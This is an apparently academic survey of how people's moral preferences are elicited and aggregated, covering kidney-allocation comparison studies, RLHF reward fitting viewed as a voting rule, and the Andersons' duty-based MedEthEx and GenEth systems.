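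The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, though these figures probably understate the difference. Models trained on an artificial respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed with each other only 89 percent of the time, so about half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting a model to a single session. The models used to compare different people were each trained on all of one person's sessions, which made them less noisy and probably raised their agreement.

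Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one survey is enough when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable or when people's preferences are clear. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, they recommend repeating the hard questions. The study had few participants, who lived mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake, so doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable than theirs.

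### Choosing to flip a coin

Someone who picks a different patient each week may not want to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 62 people fifteen kidney questions with a third option, "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another 60 people had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip for 30 percent of their answers.

Neither discarding the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient recovers the forced result from the free one.

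| How the votes were collected and counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips split equally | 77% |

When forced to choose, undecided people leaned towards the more popular patient. If they had chosen at random, the first and third figures would match. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case where this leaning seems troubling. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if allowed. A system trained on the forced answers would deny people kidneys because of one extra drink a week, a policy that most respondents did not want.

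The researchers modeled five of the reasons people may be undecided. A person might flip a coin when the gap between the patients is too small, when it is too large, when both seem undeserving, when both seem deserving, or when neither is better on every feature. In a second experiment, 132 people who could use the coin gave forty answers each, and 106 of them used it at least once. The small-gap model predicted best for 29 of them and the both-deserving model for 22. A neural network with no built-in reason for indecision was best for 30, and no single explanation covered most people. Each person's model was fitted to only twenty answers, so individual results are shaky. Still, the usual assumption that people are undecided only when the options are nearly equal looks wrong for many of them.

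Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as ignoring a feature until it passes some level. A weighted sum cannot represent such rules, because it counts a patient's fifth drink as much as the first. Many participants simplified the task by dropping features or awarding points. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions as they talked. A model fitted to all the answers from one of those four would average that person's earlier and later views.

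Flanigan and Si later searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision in the three comparisons each person had talked through. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews. Their list was broad and included phrases like "I guess", which some people use out of habit. Other remarks are harder to dismiss. One participant, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without dependants, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

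### Priorities about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si published a model in July 2026 of why such choices are hard. In it, a person has several priorities, each weighted by its importance. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, which specify what to do in every possible case. One priority might favour rules that gain the most years of life, and another might favour rules that share kidneys fairly between city and countryside.

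A survey question concerns one case, so the person must work out what each priority implies there. Flanigan and Si represent this by taking a background rule F, which fixes what happens in all other cases, and changing only its decision in the case at hand:

Δ = u(F with the kidney going to patient 1) − u(F with the kidney going to patient 2)

Here u is the priority's score for a whole rule. For years of life, Δ is the same whatever F does elsewhere, so the priority is called perfectly separable. A priority is inseparable if some background rules make patient 1 the better choice and others make patient 2 better.

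Proportionality, the wish that each group get its proper share, is inseparable. Suppose there are only two cases, equally common, and in each a kidney can go to either a city patient or a rural patient. A rule's score is minus the sum of the squared gaps between each group's actual share and its target share. The table adapts Flanigan and Si's examples to this setting.

| Target (city, rural) | Other kidney goes to | Score if this one goes to city | Score if this one goes to rural | Better choice |
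|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | City | −0.5 | 0 | Rural, by 0.5 |
| 50%, 50% | Rural | 0 | −0.5 | City, by 0.5 |
| 55%, 45% | City | −0.405 | −0.005 | Rural, by 0.4 |
| 55%, 45% | Rural | −0.005 | −0.605 | City, by 0.6 |

With equal targets, the two possible backgrounds give equally strong reasons for opposite answers. Proportionality therefore doesn't guide a person who gives both backgrounds the same weight, and they answer from their other priorities. This makes proportionality one of the preferences that, by Flanigan and Si's proof, single-case comparisons cannot detect. Because the person's other priorities have less weight, their answers look noisier, as a careless person's would. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, someone cares almost entirely about leaving nobody badly off and slightly about their own family, but the learned rule gives everything to the family.

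With a target of 55 to 45, proportionality does affect the answers, but misleadingly. The pull towards the city (0.6) exceeds the pull towards the countryside (0.4), so on average the person favours the city patient in both cases. A standard method fits these answers perfectly with a rule that gives every kidney to the city. That is the second worst of the four possible rules for this person, who wanted a nearly even split.

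The proof assumes that people treat all background rules alike, but real respondents may have a particular one in mind. Someone who believes the present system neglects rural patients will tend to pick them, so the comparisons do reflect the concern. But the fitted model treats it as a permanent bonus for living in the countryside, which will continue after the shares have evened out.

### Conflict and indifference

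Even when every priority is separable, two priorities can favor different patients. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each patient separately. The person is indifferent if the sum of the two totals falls below a threshold. The person is in conflict if the sum is above that threshold but the difference between the totals is less than a set fraction of the sum. In these invented cases, the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25.

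| Choice | Evidence for first patient | Evidence for second patient | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many more years of life, or three children | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.04 | Conflict |
| Three drinks a week, or four | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Indifference |
| Young and healthy, or old with one child | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Decided for the first |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models use only the difference, so they treat the first two rows as the same choice and predict a slight lean towards the first patient in both. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. With thresholds of zero, nobody is ever undecided, and any wavering counts as random noise. Forcing people to choose is then harmless, but only because the model's assumptions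 exclude the reasons for objecting to it.

Whether people have conflicts of this kind is partly an open question. McElfresh and colleagues tested a conflict model in which a person flips a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, and it was not the best fit for anyone who used the coin. In Flanigan and Si's less strict version, a strong reason for one patient can still decide the choice when there is a weak reason for the other.

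### Letting people say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to estimate how much forced choices worsen the decisions that follow. Each simulated person had to choose among candidates with five features, and an algorithm tried to learn the person's weights by picking the most informative questions. In the first experiment, undecided people had to answer anyway, and did so in one of three ways. Flanigan and Si measured the loss in the resulting decisions in two ways, each as a share of what was at stake.

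| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most decisions aren't close, so slightly wrong weights still lead to the right candidate. Losses in the worst cases are much larger. The learned weights were also off by 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible error, which matters to anyone who reads them as a description of the person's values.

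In the second experiment, people could say they were undecided. At a middling level of indecision, the total error in the weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. With the same 100 questions, the error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even if they chose exactly as the standard model assumes, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers help because they place the weights in a narrow band where the two sides nearly balance or hardly matter, while a choice shows only which side has more evidence. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent made almost no further difference.

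These gains are probably overestimated. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real people might use the option to avoid effort, as Flanigan and Si point out. The algorithm also used the correct definition of "undecided", but McElfresh and colleagues found that its meaning varies from person to person. When indecision was extremely common, forced choices did better. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefits of this method of picking questions also depend on the assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary.

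### The case for keeping comparisons

Comparisons are easy to answer. Freedman and colleagues' participants finished their survey of 28 pairs in seven minutes on average, without stating a principle or assigning any numbers. Answers to clear cases are very stable, and most of the cases a system handles may be clear. In the simulations, forced choices caused small losses on average. A designer who uses the answers only to break ties, repeats the hard questions and offers an "undecided" option avoids many of the problems with comparisons.

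Flanigan and Si say they want to find out when comparisons represent people faithfully, not to reject them. They suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn how much each priority matters. Someone who has said they care about proportional shares would then no longer be mistaken for someone who always prefers city patients. Translating the words into a formula is difficult, however. "Save as many people as possible" could mean in most cases or in every case, and the person may not know which they meant.

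Even if we know the formula, we can't learn the weight of a priority when its evidence cancels out exactly, as with the equal targets. To learn that weight, we have to ask people to judge more than a single case. Keswani and colleagues mention work by Caroline Johnston and others, who asked people to compare whole policies for allocating resources. Such a question could include the share of kidneys each group would receive, so a concern for proportionality could directly affect the answer. People would still compare two options, but judging statistics about many patients may be harder than choosing between two patients.

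## Comparisons that train a language model: many judgments reduced to one score

Like the kidney studies, developers of language models ask people to choose between two options, but the cases are far more varied. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt, such as a question about euthanasia, with two possible answers, and pick the better one. The developer pools everyone's picks and fits a reward function to them, which gives each answer a single score. Further training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

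If annotators disagree only because some of them make mistakes, the score estimates which answer is really better. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators hold different values, fitting the score also settles their disagreement, so the fitting procedure works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

### From picks to scores

Most reward functions rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney exchange study also used. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that an annotator picks y over z is

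σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 2, for example, gives 88 percent. Each recorded pick adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(score of the picked answer − score of the rejected answer)))

and the developer looks for the scores with the smallest total loss. A pick costs 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the picked answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

The model assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and that picks vary around it at random. Even when that is false, the scores with the smallest loss rank the answers by Borda score, which here means an answer's average share of picks against the other answers in the sample. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

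The proof assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer over every other, compares all pairs equally often, and can assign any score to each answer.

1. If the developer raises r(y) slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to a sum over the other answers z. Each term is the predicted share for y, σ(r(y) − r(z)), minus the actual share of people who prefer y to z.
2. At the minimum, no small change reduces the loss, so this sum is zero for every answer. The average win rate that the scores predict for y therefore equals its actual average win rate.
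3. Now count each answer as tying with itself, which adds the same half-win to all of them. The predicted average for an answer with score t becomes the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, and this rises with t. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

Some sets of picks have no finite best-fitting scores, for example when everyone prefers one answer to all the others. Adding a small penalty on large scores solves this and still gives the Borda ranking.

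### The majority's favourite comes second

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Actual share for the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These scores reproduce every average win rate but give the wrong win rate for every pair. B gets the highest score, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B.

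Later training can widen this small gap. In the standard formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β controls how much weight training gives to high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 gives B a probability of 51 percent and A 38 percent, while a β of 10 gives B 95 percent and A 5 percent.

Someone who wants a compromise can defend this result, because everyone ranks B first or second while 40 percent rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones. That may suit a chatbot that answers the same contested question for millions of people. A utilitarian who treats all steps in a ranking as equal, as Roberts suggests, would also pick B.

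Condorcet's followers would object that a majority ranks A first. They could add that B wins only because the developer sampled C, which everybody considers worse than B. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Critics of the Borda count also complain that it rewards bland answers.

Both sides are arguing without knowing how much the choice matters to each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which saves the majority a little reading but may make poorer students lose their chance of college. Mentioning the grant would give users a higher average benefit, but their picks between answers don't show this. Siththaranjan and colleagues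 prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such picks, even with unlimited data.

Annotators can also gain by lying, as one voter could in the earlier example of fifteen people. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would get the highest reward.

### Majority labels and near-duplicates

Many developers have several annotators judge the same pair and keep only the majority's pick. Halpern and colleagues explain that this preprocessing step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. In the example, the 60 percent who prefer A to B are recorded as 100 percent. An answer's average win rate is then the share of majority contests it wins, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. A now gets the highest reward, so a seemingly routine data-cleaning step has changed the winner. The developer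 also can no longer distinguish the narrow majority for A over B from the unanimous preference for B over C.

The choice of answers to compare can change it too. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the Borda count treats each as a separate candidate. The next table gives average win rates for the same annotators, assuming they split evenly between versions of the same answer.

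| Answers in the sample | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |
| Four versions of B, one each of A and C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.08 | A |
| Four versions of C, one each of A and B | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.38 | B |

B outranks A only when versions of C make up more than a fifth of the sample. Each person's opinions are the same in every row, so the winner depends on how often the language model happened to produce each answer.

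In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose weighting each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a space and give each sampled answer a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other sampled answer. With answers at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer joins the sample, the first two weights fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its copy share the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when the loss includes these weights, adding a close enough copy hardly changes the rewards.

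They also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator with different preferences for food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies put art first. With the weighted method, the averages barely moved. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, so it shows that the problem can happen, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often it does. The weighting also requires somebody to define when two answers are close. A crude measure would treat two answers with nearly the same wording as copies, even if they gave opposite moral advice.

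### When the score reverses a unanimous preference

If each answer's score can be set independently, the fitted rewards always satisfy the Pareto condition, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. A real reward model must also score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the answers. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, as in the Moral Machine model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

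This example adapts one from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). It has only one annotator, so all her preferences are unanimous. She weights the two features 0.5 and 1. The developer fits two weights whose squares must add up to 1, which stops the scores from growing without limit.

| Answer | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
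| X | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, and they wrongly rank Z above Y. Their total loss is 1.34, while any weights that rank Y above Z have a loss of at least 1.49. X is very different from the other two answers, so the loss falls most when the scores separate X widely from Y and Z, which requires putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss.

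With several annotators, the limit on the weights isn't necessary, because disagreement itself limits them. When people disagree, the data contain picks in both directions, and a large gap between two scores greatly increases the loss on picks that go against it. Ge and colleagues construct a case with two groups of annotators and six answers in which this happens, and their proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and nearly every other loss in common use. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof, but say it can be corrected and the theorem holds.

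Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only the majority's choice on each pair can always satisfy the Pareto condition when rewards are linear.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing weighted sums with a richer model does not generally avoid the problem. They construct violations for polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Three annotators and two features are enough, though the number of answers grows with the complexity of the model, from eight for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to the architecture behind today's language models.

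Their positive result concerns the choice of comparison data. The difference between the two answers' features gives each comparison a direction and a length (the size of the difference). If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two annotators have different priorities, the fitted linear reward satisfies the Pareto condition even for pairs that no annotator compared. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may need new data to cover the directions evenly.

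Even under these ideal conditions, the fitted reward can go against a consistent set of majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If two groups have different priorities, always following the majority means switching entirely from one group's priorities to the other's once the other group's share passes 50 percent, and many people would prefer a gradual change.

Another solution is to keep the data and change the rule. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top. For each position, they consider the answers that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most majority wins. This can be computed efficiently, but it assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each annotator's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding corrections to individual scores and keeping the total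 correction as small as possible. Unseen answers have no corrections, so the developer must score them with the linear part alone. On one dataset of real annotators, a version designed for unseen answers violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

It is unclear how much these reversals matter in practice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, but a rule that can override unanimous agreement is also unreliable when agreement is weaker. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles replace the annotators. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

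### Methods that keep the disagreement

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others proposed, replaces the score for each answer with an estimate, for any two answers, of the share of people who prefer the first. The developer trains the language model to produce a mix of answers that would win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against the answers of any rival model. In a population where 40 percent rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

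| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, which sets the reward | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Share of answers under Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Reward training favours B, although 65 percent prefer A to B. Nash learning mixes all three answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Nash learning also does better in the worst case. When annotators' choices depend very strongly on how much they benefit, its largest possible loss of average benefit is at most about half that of ordinary reward training. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a much smaller loss.

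Nash learning can mix answers, but this protects minorities less than it might seem to. In the earlier 60-40 example, A beats both other answers, so the model would always give A, which 40 percent rank last.

A maximin objective protects the worst-off group directly. The developer fits a separate reward function for each group and trains the model to raise the average reward of the group where it is lowest. The developer must know which picks come from the same group, either from demographic data or by grouping annotators whose picks are similar. One anonymous pick per person is not enough, because an even split between two answers could come from people who hardly care or from two camps with strong opposing views, and a maximin objective would treat those cases differently. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough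 to tell such populations apart.

The maximin objective also requires score levels that are comparable across groups, but picks reveal only the gaps between a group's scores. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for instance by giving each group's least favourite answer a score of 0, and defend that choice on moral grounds because the picks can't determine it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ask for no extra input at all. Their method uses ordinary anonymous picks, but fits a range of scores for each answer in place of a single one. In one version, each answer has an average μ and a spread s, and the probability of picking y over z is

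Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²))

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the Moral Machine model. A large spread indicates that people probably judge the answer by different standards.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward models had no labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and it identified helpful answers nearly as well (66 percent against 68). Scoring by the bottom of the range gives strong objectors something close to a veto. This worked well for harmful requests, but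 on a contested moral question it might eliminate every answer that takes a position.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) also uses ordinary picks, but lets the strength of preference vary from one pick to the next. On a dataset with over 1,500 annotators from varied backgrounds, this improved the fit to people's picks when each demographic group was weighted equally, while the overall fit stayed about the same. The method still learns only one ranking of the answers, so it can represent people who care more or less about a choice but not people who want opposite things.

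Before choosing among these methods, a developer has to decide what it means to preserve disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a requested point of view, and giving each answer as often as people would. Each aim also requires naming the people whose views count. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large second group favour an option. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall support of 50 percent, but it is badly wrong about both groups.

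## Duties in medical care: MedEthEx and GenEth

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson represented moral reasons explicitly, rather than leaving a system to infer them from people's choices alone. They scored each action on several moral duties, and a program then learned from cases with agreed answers which duties should take priority when they conflict.

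### Duties that can give way

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of prima facie duties, which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give his seven:

- fidelity: keep promises and agreements
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve
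- beneficence: bring about the most good
- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities

Nonmaleficence is stronger than beneficence, which explains why it seems wrong to kill one person to save five. For other conflicts between duties, Ross told people to rely on intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then do whatever they liked and claim that the duty supporting it was the most important.

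Their first program, Jeremy, avoided such conflicts by following utilitarianism. It multiplied each person's pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) by its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2) and recommended the action with the highest total. But utilitarianism can justify killing one person to save five, so they went back to Ross's several duties and looked for a procedure to decide between them.

### A refused treatment in numbers

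MedEthEx is a program that advises health workers on one dilemma. When a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program's duties come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, whose four principles are nonmaleficence, beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice, though justice plays no part in this dilemma.

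Each action gets a whole number for each duty, from 2 (strongly satisfies it) to −2 (seriously violates it). On autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores 2 if the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it isn't. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

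Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. The numbers below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, and the last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Refused treatment | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused for long-held religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
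| Drug to ease a virus's symptoms, refused because of false rumours | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, refused apparently out of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

A positive difference means the duty favours the right action, and a negative one means the duty is overridden. In the antibiotic case, respect for autonomy favours the right action by only 3 points, yet it overrides two duties that each favour the other action by 4.

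### Learning the rule

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The positive examples here are the four differences in the table. Swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative examples: (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2).

Each clause of the learned rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. To build a clause, the program starts with minimums so low that everything passes, then raises them until no negative example does. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

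The chemotherapy case has differences of (2, 2, −2). Requiring at least 1 on nonmaleficence excludes every negative example except (4, 4, −3). Requiring at least −2 on autonomy excludes that one too, so beneficence needs no minimum. The full rule has four clauses.

| Case behind the clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 |
| Virus drug | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
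| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| Surgery | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause the patient any avoidable harm or make them lose a great deal of benefit. The rule settles all 18 cases that the scales allow (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy). The health worker should accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and, of the other nine, only the two in which no harm and little or no benefit is at stake.

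*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum of duties, but the Andersons rejected that method because no fixed weights fit the agreed verdicts. Two of the training cases show this, where n, b and a are the weights of the three duties. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be larger than n + b, but the chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so a must be smaller.

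This failure depends partly on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. A rule made of minimums doesn't add points across duties, so nobody has to decide how many points of benefit equal one point of autonomy.

However, the rule is unreliable outside those 18 cases. If one action is a point worse than its rival on all three duties, both satisfy the virus-drug clause, so the rule provides no way to choose between them. No treatment refusal produces that combination, but another dilemma with the same duties might. Anderson and colleagues accept that parts of the rule are speculative and expect to correct it as new cases arise.

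### GenEth and its test

The Andersons also built EthEl, a system for eldercare. According to CogSci Summaries, EthEl uses a learned principle to determine when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer.

MedEthEx needed its duties and scales to be set in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a more general program that helps an ethicist build them up from cases. Suppose an ethicist describes driving cases by only two features, speeding and respect for the driver's autonomy. She judges that a car should take control from a reckless speeder, but not from someone driving equally fast to get a passenger to hospital. The two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, which GenEth detects as a contradiction. If she stands by both verdicts, she must add a feature, such as preventing imminent harm to a person, or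 score the existing features on a finer scale.

To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched GenEth's, and on every question most of the ethicists agreed with it.

These figures are weaker evidence for GenEth than they first appear. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also training cases, on which GenEth reproduces the verdicts it was given. Agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the principle works on new cases. Treatment refusal, the subject of MedEthEx, produced the most disagreement.

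### Where two people can disagree

Duty scores can show what a dispute is about. Suppose two doctors disagree about the chemotherapy patient. One gives accepting the refusal a 1 for autonomy, because the patient ignores clear evidence of the cancer. The other gives it a 2, thinking the patient understands the diagnosis but doesn't want to talk about it. That one-point difference changes the program's advice from "try again" to "accept". The doctors can then discuss the patient's state of mind rather than the value of autonomy, on which they may agree. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause of a principle can be traced to the cases behind it, so a doctor who dislikes the advice can also challenge those cases.

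This only works if everyone accepts the same duties. A utilitarian would count respect for autonomy only as far as it makes people better off, and someone who thinks relatives should share in medical decisions would have no way to record that view. People must also use the levels in the same way. The rule treats "some" lost benefit differently from "significant" lost benefit, and two nurses may classify the same loss differently. People who give the same score may still disagree, because Anderson and colleagues combine in one score how intensely an action affects people, for how long, and how many of them it affects.

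### Training only on agreed cases

The Andersons train their programs only on cases where ethicists agree about the right action. For MedEthEx, they relied on a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on their own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. The program therefore learns to resolve conflicts between duties but not disagreements between people. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, it performs moral aggregation, which combines considerations, but not social aggregation, which combines people's judgments.

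Anderson and Anderson defend this choice by arguing that ethicists agree about many particular cases even when their theories differ, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree about a case, Anderson and Anderson think a machine shouldn't decide it. An advisory program can leave such cases to its user, and the ethicists can use the scores to see whether they differ over the relevant features, the degrees or the relative weights.

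This seems reasonable for a narrow advisory program. Four agreed cases were enough to settle 18, and a hospital would probably prefer no advice to advice that half its ethicists reject. The claim about machines is more doubtful. The ethicists agreed more about reminders, rescue and driving than about treatment refusals, but there were only five of them. Moral Machine players and the German commission, for instance, disagreed about whether a car may choose by age.

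The more serious difficulty is that the filter applies only to training. Once GenEth has a principle, it also answers questions on which people disagree. On 11 of the 28 test questions, at least one ethicist rejected its answer, but nothing in the principle marks those questions as disputed. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a later version could attach a degree of certainty to each clause, based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A program could then pass uncertain cases to a person.

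Passing a case on isn't always neutral, though. In assisted driving, it leaves the driver in control, which is one of the two actions in dispute. When a hospital's staff disagree about a case and must act that day, the method gives them no way to settle it. Patients and relatives, who have more at stake than the ethicists, have no say in which cases count as agreed.

### Reasons that change other reasons

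The more recent *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) also uses explicit moral reasons and gives each one a weight, but lets other facts strengthen, weaken or cancel it. In the paper's example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier that day, is sitting next to you. Then your mother releases you from the promise, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft.

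| Reason | Weight at first | Weight after the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| For eating it: you promised | 2 | 0 |
| For eating it: you would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| For giving it away: she is hungry | 3 | 3 |
| For giving it away: she would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| Against giving it away: she stole a toy | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for eating it** | **4** | **2** |
| **Total for giving it away** | **2** | **4** |

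The release cancels the promise, and her regret reduces the weight of the theft by 2. The same approach could also handle treatment refusals. A patient's false belief would weaken the reason to respect the refusal, so a weighted sum could fit the agreed verdicts without artificially stretching the autonomy scale.

Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates sets of weights and favours those that get the most training cases right. After training on 200 computer-generated cases involving 50 considerations, it chose correctly in about 90 percent of new ones. Equal weights were already right 62 to 73 percent of the time, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing which facts affect which reasons, and an expert would still have to supply that knowledge.

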